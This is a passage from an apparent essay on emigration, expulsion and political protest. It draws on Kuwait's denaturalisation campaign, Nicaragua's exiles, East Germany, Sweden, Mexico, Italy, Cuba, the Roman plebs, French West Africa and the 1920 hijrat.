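Kuwait also once sought the people it later rejected. ICWA's *Who your daddy isn't* relates that after independence in 1961 the government encouraged Bedouin to immigrate and made them citizens, partly to strengthen the country against Iraqi claims and partly to balance the merchant families of the old town. A member of the ruling family who hoped to become crown prince then reclassified many of them so that they could vote and stand for parliament. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. Later generations of Bedouin politicians formed the core of the opposition.

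Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah of Kuwait came to power in December 2023. His government began withdrawing people's citizenship on 4 March 2024, starting with eleven people, and expanded this into a mass campaign that autumn, after he had dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. The latest official total is "nearly 50,000", which the interior minister, Sheikh Fahad Yousef al-Sabah, gave in August 2025 (The National, *Everyone 'under review' as Kuwait revokes citizenship of nearly 50,000 people*, 2025). The government has since stopped publishing regular totals.

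The Newsroom Initiative, an independent monitor, counted 71,059 people stripped of citizenship in Kuwait's official gazette by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 per cent of citizens. Officials withdrew citizenship from another 1,266 people in late April (Arab Times, *Kuwait Issues 6 Decrees Revoking Citizenship from 1,266, Including Dependents*, 2026) and 2,192 in June (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). The most recent batch, of 415, included a billionaire (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). These three batches bring the total to about 75,000 before dependants. A Kuwaiti academic who spoke anonymously to New Lines Magazine put the number with dependants at between 250,000 and 300,000, and the magazine's later sources confirmed that figure.

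Most of the people who have lost their citizenship had become Kuwaiti legally, although the government's main explanation is that it is removing forgers and people who secretly hold a second nationality. Those who had become Kuwaiti legally include women who married Kuwaitis, children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers, and people naturalised for services to the country, such as singers and footballers. The Newsroom Initiative estimated that 31,703 wives, widows and divorcees lost their citizenship in the two months from mid-December 2024.

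Another explanation is that the state wants to divide its oil money among fewer people. Kuwaiti citizens receive state jobs, housing and allowances, and salaries and subsidies take up about 80 per cent of the budget, according to Semafor. Langworthy (2025) calls these benefits “citizenship rents”, income that depends on nationality more than on work, and suggests that the state can limit claims on the oil wealth by controlling who is a citizen. Andrew McIntosh of the rights group Salam told Middle East Eye (*Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*) that he sees the campaign partly as a way of preserving welfare without sinking the economy. The minister has cited abuse of welfare benefits as a reason for reform.

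If a fixed sum were divided equally among 1.545 million citizens, removing 75,000 of them would raise each remaining share by about 5 per cent, and removing 300,000 would raise it by about 24 per cent. Citizens who kept their nationality would have a reason to approve of the removals, like the voters in the imagined state whose income comes from machines.

The state makes these savings only if it stops paying the people it removes, and in many cases it has not. Cornish and Al Omran (2025) report in *Kuwait*, for the Financial Times, that in December 2024, after public dismay, the government promised to restore pensions and other benefits to women naturalised by marriage. About two-thirds of those who had lost citizenship by then were such women. The country's largest bank was also preparing for losses on loans to people whose legal position had collapsed. The savings may still come later,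 because the children of former citizens will have weaker claims than their parents had.

Politics explains some of the choices better than money does. An amendment to the citizenship law has restricted voting to citizens by origin, which excludes naturalised Kuwaitis and their descendants. Asked whether the campaign would shrink the nation, the minister answered, “Let the population be whatever it will”, so long as it descended from native Kuwaitis. In Jadaliyya's *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, a discussion among scholars, Claire Beaugrand describes an attempt to reduce the number of citizens for political and security reasons, though she thinks officials probably also expected to save on welfare. In the same discussion, Saher Sawdawi finds no consistent rationale beyond the “shared expendability” of people the state once wanted. Money was probably one motive among several, but nobody has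 published figures showing how much it mattered.

Kuwait's government paused its withdrawals of citizenship and softened its language when Iranian missiles and drones began to strike the country in early 2026. Days after the ceasefire, it withdrew citizenship from more than 2,000 people. A government under attack has more need of its people's loyalty, but Kuwait may also have paused because it had no officials to spare.

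### Nicaragua's removal of its opponents

On 9 February 2023 Daniel Ortega's government released 222 political prisoners and put them on a US-chartered plane to Washington. A court declared them traitors, and the legislature passed a law the same day taking away their nationality. Six days later judges declared 94 more people traitors, took away their nationality and ordered the confiscation of their property. Most of the 94 were already abroad, and they included the novelist Sergio Ramírez, Ortega's vice-president in the 1980s.

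Removing 316 people from a country of nearly seven million could not noticeably change public spending. Nicaragua's government was getting rid of journalists, priests, students and rival candidates, and it did not treat ordinary emigrants this way. Hundreds of thousands of Nicaraguans had left in the preceding years, and the money they sent home equaled about a quarter of the country's economic output. Ortega could value that money and still want his critics out of the country. Fidel Castro had used emigration to similar effect in 1980, when he let about 125,000 Cubans leave from the port of Mariel.

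Bishop Rolando Álvarez, a prominent critic, refused to board the plane. The next day a court sentenced him to more than 26 years in prison and took away his nationality. The government held him for almost a year, while Catholics around the world campaigned for his release, and then sent him to Rome after talks with the Vatican. His refusal embarrassed Ortega but did not prevent his exile.

### Who still has leverage

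Exit in Hirschman's sense requires a choice, even if a bad government has made staying miserable. The threat to leave gives a person leverage if the ruler would rather keep him. In assisted emigration, someone else pays for the move, usually because the payer also gains from it. Threatening to leave then gives a tenant no leverage, but if he is able to refuse, he may get his fare paid, his arrears cancelled and his cattle bought. Matheson offered terms like these on Lewis. Because he could evict tenants who refused, they had little chance of getting much more.

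When a government expels someone, it decides whether she leaves, and her only remaining leverage is the trouble she can cause by resisting or by speaking out from abroad. People who lose their citizenship may stay in the country. Kuwait's campaign to revoke citizenship mainly reduced the number of people with a claim on the state, in a country where foreigners already outnumber citizens by about two to one.

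Losing citizenship can also make it harder to leave. A young businessman whom Cornish and Al Omran call Faisal was about to fly out of Kuwait when officials took his passport because his naturalised father had lost his citizenship. He wanted to move to Dubai, but he could not get the documents needed even to apply for residence in Kuwait. In the game's terms, the state had reduced both his value to it and his prospects elsewhere.

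The people most at risk of removal therefore need protection that does not depend on their being useful. The Highlanders eventually got it through legislation. In the 1880s crofters withheld rents and occupied land, and many of them gained the vote in 1884. Two years later the Crofters Holdings Act gave them security of tenure as long as they paid a fair rent, so landlords could no longer clear them simply because sheep would earn more. The people Gordon shipped to Canada had left at least 35 years before the Act.

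Laws protect people only where someone independent can enforce them, and Kuwaiti courts cannot review withdrawals of citizenship. In March 2025, a year after the campaign of withdrawals began, the government set up a complaints committee, which received more than 5,000 complaints within about two months. But the committee reports to the cabinet that made the decisions, according to *Citizens’ rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*, published by the Gulf human rights group GCHR.

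International law has done little better. The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness forbids governments to withdraw nationality on political grounds. Nicaragua joined it in 2013 but took away its opponents' nationality ten years later, and Kuwait has never joined. In June 2026 the United Nations rapporteur on violence against women urged Kuwait to suspend the withdrawals, but the government did not reply and continued them.

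Other countries can obstruct an expulsion by refusing to admit the person. When Kuwait told a woman who had been a Saudi citizen until 2004 to recover her old nationality, Saudi Arabia refused to help and said Kuwait must deal with the consequences. The refusal left her stateless, and Kuwait still denied her citizenship. By contrast, the minister said in February 2026 that more than 60 per cent of the women naturalised by marriage had returned to their original nationalities, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait prepares to enact new citizenship law* (2026). A foreign government that takes people back spares them statelessness but also makes it easier to get rid of them. Similarly, the American offer to fly out Nicaragua's prisoners freed them from jail but also rid Ortega of his opponents.

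Kuwait's clearest concession, a promise to restore benefits, came after the withdrawals had reached thousands of ordinary households. Many of the wives' Kuwaiti husbands and children were still citizens and could complain at home. One lawmaker told Cornish and Al Omran that the government had crossed a line when it “entered all the houses in Kuwait”.

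## Whether emigration strengthens or weakens protest at home

A government that is glad to lose someone has no reason to heed her threat to leave, but her departure may still cause it trouble. Neighbours who see her go may realise that others share their discontent and start to protest. But her departure may also weaken protest, if she would have led it. Emigration seems to have encouraged protest in some places and discouraged it in others.

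### A signal or a safety valve

People who fear punishment hide what they think of their government, so each of them may believe that hardly anyone else is unhappy. The economist Timur Kuran described each person as having a threshold, the number of others who must show their discontent before that person will protest. Thresholds differ from person to person.

Suppose ten villagers dislike their government. Two of them will protest once one other person openly shows discontent. The other eight each need a different number of people to do so first, from two up to nine. Nobody protests, because nobody will go first. If one of the two boldest villagers emigrates openly, and her neighbours take this as a sign of discontent, the other bold villager protests. That brings out the next villager, and so on until all nine who remain are protesting. If the five boldest leave openly instead, everyone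 who remains still protests, but there are only five of them.

Suppose an eleventh villager is willing to protest alone. If she stays, the whole village follows her example. If the government lets her emigrate quietly, so that the others infer nothing from her absence, nobody protests, and emigration has worked as a safety valve.

Nobody's income or skill matters in this example, so emigration could start or prevent a protest even if the government had no use for anyone's work. Whether a protest achieves anything depends on what the protesters can do to the government.

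### East Germany's quiet emigration of 1984

Five years before its government fell, East Germany tried to ease discontent by letting more people emigrate. After building the Wall, it had let few people leave legally except pensioners and the sick or disabled. By 1983 it was close to bankruptcy, because Western countries had stopped lending to the communist bloc after Poland suppressed the Solidarity trade union. West Germany offered two loans of a billion marks each and asked for easier emigration and other concessions in return. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed East Germany to accept international commitments on reuniting families. In September 1983 the government allowed people with relatives abroad to apply to leave.

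First-time applications to emigrate rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (Lueders, 2025) estimates that about 65,200 more people left in 1984 and 1985 than would have left at the earlier rate. Officials still chose who could go, and saw a chance to be rid of "enemies, criminal elements, and other incorrigibles". The application process helped to identify such people, because officials usually rejected a first application and applicants risked harassment, demotion or dismissal. Those who persisted were probably the most willing to defy the government.

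Lueders compared counties that lost many people in 1984 with counties that lost few, using the state's crime records from eight years between 1976 and 1989. In the first year after the wave, political crimes fell in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, by about 15 per cent for illegal border crossings and 13 per cent for other offences. But attempts to cross the border illegally rose steeply from 1987. Over the whole period after the reform, these attempts increased by more than 200 per cent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and petitions about exit visas by about 51 per cent.

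Stricter policing does not seem to explain the increase, because successful illegal crossings rose too. People had learned from their neighbours that defying the authorities was a way to get a visa, and those who had left could help others to follow. According to an internal government report, "every permitted exit generates, as a rule, one or two new applicants". Ordinary crime fell by about 9 per cent in the high-emigration counties, but this result disappears when Lueders counts crimes per resident, so it may only reflect the smaller population.

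Emigration thus worked as a safety valve for a year or two, and then it increased demand to emigrate. It did not clearly increase demand for reform, since political crimes unrelated to the border showed no lasting change. These effects did not depend on the emigrants being valuable workers, although many were. People of working age made up about 75 percent of emigrants in the first half of 1984, up from about 50 percent a year earlier.

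### East Germany in 1989

In May 1989 Hungary, a communist ally of East Germany, began to dismantle the fence on its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary on holiday, and that summer thousands stayed there or took refuge in West German embassies. On 11 September Hungary let them cross into Austria, and tens of thousands did so within weeks. The East German government agreed to let those who had crowded into the West German embassy in Prague go west by train, but insisted that the trains pass through East Germany so that it could claim to be expelling them. On 2 October the ruling party's newspaper printed a comment that nobody should shed tears for those who left. Two days later thousands of people fought with police at Dresden's main station as they tried to reach the trains.

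For years, people in Leipzig had met on Monday evenings to pray for peace in the Nikolaikirche, a Protestant church. In early September 1989 some of them began to demonstrate outside, and would-be emigrants shouted "We want out". Over the following weeks, other demonstrators replied "We're staying here", meaning that they would stay and demand reform. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched. The authorities had assembled police, soldiers and factory militias to stop them, but the commanders held back. Later marches were much larger. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, resigned on 18 October, and the government opened the Wall on 9 November. About 340,000 people moved to West Germany that year, roughly 2 per cent of the population.

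These events did not fit Hirschman's 1978 argument that people make little use of voice where they can readily leave. East Germany had seemed a good example, because its critics could settle in West Germany, which treated them as citizens, and its opposition was weaker than Poland's. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman acknowledged that flight and protest had grown together in 1989 and had jointly brought down the regime.

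He explained the change by how visible the departures had become. People fled for private reasons, and those who went in 1984 had left, in the words of a Protestant bishop he quoted, "secretly, softly, and silently". In 1989 West German television, which most East Germans could watch, showed the embassies and the trains. Everyone could see that the state no longer controlled its borders and that a great many people wanted to leave. This encouraged others who wanted to go, but it also alarmed people who had meant to stay, and some of them protested to demand changes that would make the country worth staying in.

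In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), Pfaff argues that mass departure gave protesters a focal point, an event that many people could react to at once without organising beforehand. In a 2003 article comparing East German districts, Pfaff and the sociologist Hyojoung Kim found that protest rose with emigration up to a moderate level, but fell where emigration was very high. They concluded that departures reveal discontent, but that heavy emigration also breaks up the circles of friends and colleagues through which people organise. The village example shows the same pattern, with no protesters when nobody leaves, nine after one open departure and five after five departures.

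The protesters succeeded partly because the government could not be sure of its own forces. Some members of the factory militias refused to turn out in Leipzig, which could not have happened if machines had policed the city. The Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks. East Germany also depended on Western credit, which it would have put at risk by shooting demonstrators. The flight of young workers and doctors hurt the economy, but the economic damage did not make the marches hard to stop. Emigration could still have started the protests if everyone who fled had been unemployed.

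After the Wall opened, East Germans used emigration to put pressure on the West German government. About 2,000 people a day were moving west in early 1990, and demonstrators chanted that they would stay if the West German mark came to them and go to it if it did not. In February the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, offered a currency union, which took effect on 1 July. One of several reasons for the offer was that West Germany had to house and support the people who arrived. The threat to leave worked because West Germany was obliged to admit the migrants and bear the expense, so it did not depend on the value of their work at home.

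### Swedish emigration and the labour movement

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States, equal to a quarter of Sweden's average population in those years. Karadja and Prawitz (2018), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, asked whether the places that lost more people became more politically active. They could not simply compare places with high and low emigration, because especially powerful landlords or employers may have led people to leave some places and would also have kept unions weak there.

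Karadja and Prawitz needed a cause of emigration that had not affected politics in any other way. They started with the severe frosts that ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867 and set off the first large wave of emigration. A frost drove more people abroad from places near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two main emigration ports, because the journey from there was cheaper. Frost and closeness to a port could each have affected politics directly, for example if frost made a place poorer, so they controlled for each and used only the combination of the two. Early emigrants sent tickets home to relatives, so places that lost people in the 1860s went on losing them for decades.

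| Outcome in a municipality | If emigration were | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | twice as high | up 2.3 percentage points |
| Participation in the general strike of 1909 | 10 per cent higher | up 0.32 points |
| Vote for left-wing parties, 1911–1921 (average 24 per cent) | 10 per cent higher | up 1.2 points |
| Turnout, 1911–1921 (average 60 per cent) | 10 per cent higher | up 0.8 points |
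| Welfare spending per resident, 1919 | twice as high | up about 40 per cent |

These effects are large enough that an increase of 2.3 points in membership would move an average municipality into the top tenth. Welfare spending was already higher in high-emigration places in 1918, when a rich resident could have up to 40 votes in local elections and a poor one none. Karadja and Prawitz think wealthy voters may have been making concessions to keep people from leaving.

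Their preferred explanation is that emigration gave the people who stayed the option of leaving too. Employers could dismiss, evict and blacklist union members, but a worker with a brother in Minnesota had less to fear from this. Employers also had fewer workers to choose from, and there is some evidence that wages rose. In Clark and colleagues' terms, emigration made the threat to leave more credible and each remaining worker more valuable.

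Karadja and Prawitz also considered other explanations for the effect. If emigrants had been sending home American ideas, Sweden's free churches and temperance lodges, which were strongly influenced by the United States, should have grown, but emigration did not increase their membership. The loss of people with particular political views could not explain the whole effect either, because the effect remained even assuming that none of the emigrants would have joined the labour movement.

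Swedish landowners worried about losing labour to emigration, and others worried about losing soldiers. In an earlier version of the study, Karadja and Prawitz (2016) describe a government commission appointed to find ways to end mass emigration. The commission's 21-volume report of 1913 recommended reforms to persuade people to stay and did not propose to stop them from leaving.

The threat to emigrate can strengthen protest only if workers are economically valuable in both countries. Swedish workers' threats to leave for America had force because Swedish employers needed their labor and American employers wanted it. Neither condition would hold under full automation.

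The Swedish result is disputed. In a comment on *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Journal of Political Economy, 2019), Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) argued that the combination of frost and port distance does not soundly isolate the effect of emigration. In his view, Karadja and Prawitz did not account for migration within Sweden or for other differences between municipalities that correlate with frost and distance, and their emigration figures contain non-random errors. He also argued that frost and distance predict emigration too weakly to support the conclusions. He reports that correcting any one of these problems makes the relationship between emigration and politics disappear.

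The published comment also objects to how the original study calculated its statistical uncertainty. The calculation matters because Karadja and Prawitz took each municipality's temperatures from the nearest weather station. Neighbouring municipalities could share the same readings, so the roughly 2,400 municipalities provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests.

### Mexico and Italy

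In Mexico, emigration seems to have weakened people's efforts to change things at home. After the revolution of the 1910s, villages could petition the government for land from large estates, and Frim-Abrams (2024), in *Seminar Summary*, reports that about half of Mexico's land changed hands this way. But landowners attacked petitioners, officials punished them, and decisions could take a long time. Many Mexicans went to work in the United States instead.

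The political scientist Emily Sellars argues that the option to emigrate discouraged villagers from organising in two ways. People who can leave are less willing to take risks for a change they may not be there to enjoy, she explains in a summary of her book published by the University of Oxford. Those who cannot leave see this, expect any joint effort to fail, and hold back too. The authorities then face little pressure to reform, which gives people another reason to leave.

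Sellars (2016) used the American stock market crash of 1929 to test whether emigration weakened pressure for land reform in Mexico. The crash ended most migration to the United States for reasons unrelated to Mexican land politics. Land reform in high-emigration areas lagged behind that in low-emigration areas until 1929, and the pattern reversed after 1930. She later reported similar shifts across Mexico between 1917 and 2000, with more mobilisation and land redistribution when migration became harder, and less when it became easier.

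Comparing areas in this way removes the effect of changes that were the same throughout the country, such as the arrival of a president who favoured land reform, but it does not entirely separate the closing of the border from the other effects of the Depression. High-emigration areas also lost the money migrants had sent home and had to absorb those who returned, so villagers there may have asked for land simply because they had become poorer.

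Swedish unions and Mexican petitioners may have responded differently to emigration because they wanted different things. A union could win higher wages within months, and a blacklisted member could still emigrate. A villager who petitioned for land had to stay in the village, perhaps for years, to receive any. Gehlbach's model, in which a better life abroad makes people less inclined to organise, fits the Mexican case better than the Swedish one.

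The Mexican mechanism can work even if nobody at home needs the people who leave. Landowners lost workers to emigration, but Sellars found that they often tolerated or encouraged it because it protected their land from organised peasants. The mechanism does require another country to admit the emigrants. If automation led rich countries to stop admitting workers, Sellars's argument implies that people in poorer countries would have more reason to organise at home, but it does not imply that their governments would have more reason to give way.

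Italy provides a recent example from a democracy. Many Italians moved abroad for work during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Anelli and Peri's *Does Emigration Delay Political Change?* estimates how this emigration affected local politics. Municipalities that had sent emigrants to a particular country in the past already had contacts there, so more of their residents left when that country's economy offered jobs. Anelli and Peri used these older connections and economic conditions abroad to predict how many people would leave each municipality for reasons unrelated to its own politics.

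Municipalities that had more emigration had fewer young people, graduates and women among their politicians. Fewer people took part in politics, and parties that opposed the status quo received a smaller share of the vote. The national authorities were also more likely to dismiss the municipal council for inefficiency or corruption. The published abstract, listed under Anelli (2017), describes the first effect as slower growth in the share of young, educated and female officials.

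Some of this may simply reflect the absence of the people who left. If young graduates leave, fewer of them can stand for the council, even if nobody who stays has changed their mind about politics. Turnout could also fall because some emigrants remain on the local electoral roll and do not vote. Either way, the municipality lost people who might have pressed for change, whether or not their work was valuable, although Anelli and Peri also found that fewer new firms opened where emigration was higher.

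### Why autocrats open or close their borders

About 79 per cent of today's autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign travel to some extent, compared with 4 per cent of democracies, according to figures Lueders cites. In *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, Miller and Peters (2018) used half a century of migration data to study why autocrats open or close their borders. Emigration can help an autocrat by removing disloyal people and bringing in trade, investment and money from abroad. It can also harm the autocrat, because emigrants who live in a democracy may come to want one at home.

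Peters and Miller's findings suggest that the political effect of emigration depends partly on where people go. Countries whose emigrants went mostly to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their autocrats restricted emigration more. Where people left mainly for economic reasons, autocrats tended to stay in power longer and allowed freer departure. Peters and Miller's later *Emigration and Political Contestation* (2022) found that greater emigration reduces political violence at home, partly because aggrieved people leave.

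The money that emigrants send home, known as remittances, can help either a government or its opponents. The political scientist Faisal Ahmed argued that families who receive it need less from the state, so an autocrat can spend less on welfare and more on his supporters. Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright argued that it can also weaken a ruling party that wins votes by handing out food and jobs, because voters with relatives abroad can do without them. They found that remittances made democracy more likely in dictatorships run by such parties. Remittances can also help people protest. *Remittances and Protest against Crime in Mexico* starts from the idea that people with more resources have more time to organise and more confidence that protest will work.

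These effects depend on what emigrants earn abroad and have little to do with what their work was worth at home. Without remittances, autocrats would have one less reason to open the border, but they would still have reasons to let critics leave and to keep other citizens away from democracies.

### Cuba

In April 1980 a group of Cubans crashed a bus through the gates of the Peruvian embassy in Havana to seek asylum. Fidel Castro withdrew the guards, and within days about 10,000 people had crowded into the grounds, publicly showing how many wanted to leave. Castro then opened the port of Mariel to boats from Florida, and about 125,000 people, more than 1 per cent of the population, left by the autumn. Officials put some prisoners and psychiatric patients on the boats, and organised crowds insulted or beat people who were preparing to go.

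Besides punishing the emigrants, the insults may have persuaded other Cubans that those leaving were criminals and traitors, which would have made the departures look less like a sign that ordinary people were discontented. No wave of protest followed, unlike in East Germany nine years later.

Castro used emigration in a similar way in 1994. The Soviet collapse had ended subsidies to Cuba, and the Cuban economy had shrunk by about a third. On 5 August crowds rioted on Havana's seafront. Castro then ordered the coastguard to stop preventing departures, and more than 30,000 people left on rafts and small boats within weeks. The United States, which had long admitted nearly all Cubans who reached it, began to intercept them at sea and hold them at its base in Guantánamo Bay. In September, to end the arrivals by sea, it agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year legally, and Cuba began stopping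 the rafts again. Castro had rid himself of discontented people and won a concession from the United States.

Cuba's largest exodus began after the protests of 11 July 2021, when people in dozens of towns demonstrated against shortages, power cuts and the government. Courts sent hundreds of protesters to prison, some for more than 20 years. That November Nicaragua, an ally of Cuba, stopped requiring visas from Cubans, who could then fly there and travel overland to the United States. American border officials recorded more than 600,000 encounters with Cubans in the three fiscal years from 2022 to 2024. Cuba's official population fell from about 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to under 9.8 million at the end of 2024, and independent estimates were lower.

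Smaller protests continued, including one in Santiago de Cuba in March 2024 over food and electricity, but none by the end of that year was as large as those of July 2021. Emigration probably helped to limit protest, but so did the long prison sentences, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The government lost people it needed. Official statistics recorded about 12,000 fewer doctors in 2022 than in 2021, in a country that earns much of its foreign currency by sending doctors to work abroad. The government required many medical specialists to get permission before travelling, but did little to stop most other people from leaving. It seems to have valued most people's work at home less than the relief from discontent their leaving would bring and the money they would send back.

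In early 2025, the United States closed its land border to most asylum seekers and began to end the programme under which Cubans with American sponsors could enter. A year later, after capturing Maduro, it cut off the Venezuelan oil that Cuba had relied on. Cubans then faced worse shortages and had fewer ways to leave, conditions under which Sellars would expect more of them to organise.

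## Leaving together as a form of noncooperation

Most Cubans who emigrate go alone or with their families and ask their government for nothing except permission. When a whole village or army leaves at once, its members can announce why they are going and what would bring them back, which makes their departure resemble a strike.

### What turns a departure into noncooperation

People who act together can have a value to a ruler that none of them has alone. Suppose a commander has 100 soldiers and needs 80 to hold a city wall. If ten desert over a year, he can spare them and may find replacements. If 40 leave on the same night, he can't hold the wall, and he would concede a lot to get them back. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, each soldier's L is small but the group's is large.

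People who state their grievance when they leave supply the detail that Hirschman found missing from silent exit, and by offering to return they give the ruler a reason to act on it. In the game, a citizen who leaves cannot move again. If she could offer to come back in exchange for the benefit, the government would accept under the same condition that makes a threat to leave work. The offer would have one advantage over the threat, because a government that had doubted she would leave would already have seen her do it.

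The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1928–2018) made collective departure part of a general theory of power, which the Albert Einstein Institution's *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* presents in abridged form. Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and punishing those who refuse does not replace their help, just as shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch does not get it dug. Sharp concluded that refusal thwarts a ruler in proportion to how many people refuse and how much he depends on them.

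Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action. The first 54 are mainly symbolic, such as marches and vigils, and he thought them weaker than noncooperation. Protest emigration is number 70. It belongs to a group called "withdrawal from the social system", which also includes the flight of workers and "collective disappearance", in which the people of a small area abandon their homes. Sharp also called protest emigration *hijrat*, the Urdu form of the Arabic word for Muhammad's move from Mecca to Medina in 622.

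Sharp's list defines protest emigration as permanent. People who will never come back have nothing to offer a ruler in exchange for a concession, so they can pressure him only if he fears others will follow. Perhaps for this reason, the Satyagraha Foundation's *The Technique of Nonviolent Action* classes voluntary emigration as a symbolic protest. Sharp also advised campaigners to make specific demands that their opponents can grant.

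### The Roman plebs in 494 BC

The Roman historian Livy, who wrote almost five centuries after the event, tells the best-known story of a departure that worked. The plebs, the citizens outside Rome's hereditary ruling class, left because they were angry that creditors could force debtors into servitude, according to an ancient summary of his work that Livius publishes as *Livy, Periochae 1-5*.

The people who walked out were soldiers. According to Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (English translation, 1912), the senate feared that the men would plot if it disbanded the army, so it ordered them out of the city on the pretext of a new war. They were still bound by their oath to the consuls, the two chief magistrates. They considered killing the consuls to escape the oath, but decided that a crime could not cancel a religious obligation. A man called Sicinius persuaded them to ignore the consuls and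 withdraw to the Sacred Mount, a hill three miles from Rome.

The soldiers built a fortified camp, took only what they needed to live on, and attacked nobody. In the city, the remaining plebeians feared violence from the patricians, the ruling class, and the patricians feared the plebeians. Livy reports that people asked what would happen if a foreign war broke out. The senate sent Menenius Agrippa, a popular man of plebeian origin, who told the soldiers a fable in which the other parts of the body starve the belly for being idle and waste away themselves. Rome was vulnerable without its soldiers, but Agrippa was arguing that they also needed Rome.

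In Plutarch's life of the Roman general Coriolanus, the plebeians shouted as they left Rome that they could find air, water and a burial place anywhere in Italy, and that all Rome added was wounds and death in wars for the rich. In effect, they were claiming that their threat to leave was credible.

The settlement gave the plebs their own magistrates, the tribunes, who could protect plebeians against the consuls and whom nobody was allowed to harm. The terms Livy reports did not cancel any debts. The soldiers gave up their strongest position by going home, but the tribunes would still protect them when Rome was at peace. Within the year a consul was leading an army against the Volscians, a neighbouring people.

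It is doubtful how much of this happened. Livy himself mentions another version, in which the plebs went to the Aventine, a hill beside the city, and notes disagreement about how many tribunes they first elected. In Theodor Mommsen's nineteenth-century account, reproduced by Ellopos, the negotiator is the dictator Manius Valerius, and the soldiers threaten to found a new city on some of Rome's most fertile land. The introduction to the *Complete Works of Livy* gives the traditional view that Gauls destroyed Rome's early records when they sacked the city in 387 BC. A study republished by Brewminate calls most of the period "shrouded in legend". The story is therefore better evidence of how later Romans thought a withdrawal could work than of what one achieved.

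### Flight from French West Africa

France needed many soldiers and workers from its West African colonies. It conscripted men during the First World War and continued to do so afterwards, and its officials made villagers work on roads, railways and European farms. It used Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, the most for labour. Mandé writes in *Labour market in colonial Africa* that the French regarded the colony as a "manpower reservoir" and sent its people to build railways elsewhere.

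Many villagers escaped across the border, often to the British Gold Coast, now Ghana, where cocoa farmers paid wages. Historians estimate that more than 12,000 people left Ivory Coast for the Gold Coast in 1916 and 1917. Asiwaju argues in *Migrations as Revolt* (1976) that historians had neglected such migrations because they looked for economic motives when they studied migrants and for battles when they studied protest. Much the same resentments drove some people over the border and led others to take up arms.

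Leaving in protest is hard to distinguish from leaving to find work, since the same journey could be both. Zuber describes the men who went from Upper Volta to the Gold Coast in the 1930s as looking for employment. People who left quietly also had good reason not to announce a grievance, because officials could punish the relatives they left behind.

The Abron, a people on the border between Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast, made their reasons for leaving public. In January 1942, when the Vichy government controlled French West Africa, their king led thousands of his subjects into the Gold Coast and declared support for Charles de Gaulle's Free French. Their departure was unusual because most villagers who left had no leader to negotiate for them and did not say on what terms they would return.

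France lost workers, soldiers and taxes when people fled, but their flight did not end forced labour. A law did that in April 1946, after Félix Houphouët-Boigny, an elected deputy from Ivory Coast, brought it before the parliament in Paris. People who stayed also had some success in opposing the breakup of Upper Volta. France had divided the colony in 1932 because it saw little economic interest in it, and gave Ivory Coast the largest share. *L'éclatement de la Haute-Volta et de la Côte d'Ivoire* (Kobi, 2019) describes protests by the Mossi, Upper Volta's largest ethnic group, and their king, the Moro Naba. France restored the colony in 1947.

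### The hijrat of 1920

After Turkey's defeat in the First World War, Indian Muslims campaigned to preserve the powers of the Ottoman sultan, whom they regarded as caliph, the head of the world's Muslims. In 1919, two leaders of this Khilafat movement, the brothers Muhammad and Shaukat Ali, told the Viceroy that when a land is unsafe for Islam, Muslims must fight or leave. They argued that Indian Muslims were too weak to fight, so they should move to a freer country and return when India was safe again. Qureshi (1979), in *The 'Ulamā' of British India and the Hijrat of 1920*, explains that the brothers had in mind the Prophet Muhammad, who returned to Mecca as its conqueror after eight years. Supporters of the emigration, or hijrat, thus planned to return, but they did not offer to do so in exchange for a concession.

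Religious scholars disagreed about whether Muslims had to go. Abu'l-Kalam Azad ruled that emigration was now a duty, though he accepted that the whole Muslim population could not leave and told those who stayed to stop cooperating with the government. 'Abd al-Bari, who led an important seminary in Lucknow, thought it commendable at most, but his telegram answering an enquiry was so brief that newspapers reported he had ordered it.

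Amanullah, the Amir of Afghanistan, had promised in February to welcome emigrants. He was about to negotiate with the British, and Qureshi thinks he made the promise mainly to frighten them. Only about 133 people had left by the end of June. In July a special train of emigrants arrived from Sindh, and a fight at a small station near Peshawar ended with British soldiers shooting an emigrant dead. Whole villages on the north-west frontier then prepared to leave. Farmers sold buffaloes worth 200 rupees for 40, and in some places nobody would give 100 rupees for land worth 10,000.

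By 12 August more than 40,000 people had crossed into Afghanistan, which could not feed or settle them. The Amir had suspended immigration in an order dated 9 August. On 14 August about 7,000 people marched to the border singing, and a guard of 50 men could not stop them. Qureshi estimates that over 60,000 people left in all and that about three-quarters came back. Other counts of those who left range from 18,000 to two million. Many people died of exhaustion or disease, and graves lined the road to Kabul.

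The British did not give way on Turkey. *Hijrat* (Reetz, 1995) shows from their files that the civil authorities reacted calmly. On 13 August the Viceroy told London that he had not interfered because repression would only increase the excitement, which "if left alone will exhaust itself". He also expected the Afghans to stop the migration because they lacked food and money. The army was more worried, because rumours that the British had attacked the holy places of Islam might turn its Muslim soldiers against them. Reetz thinks a longer movement could have severely tested the loyalty of the soldiers and police.

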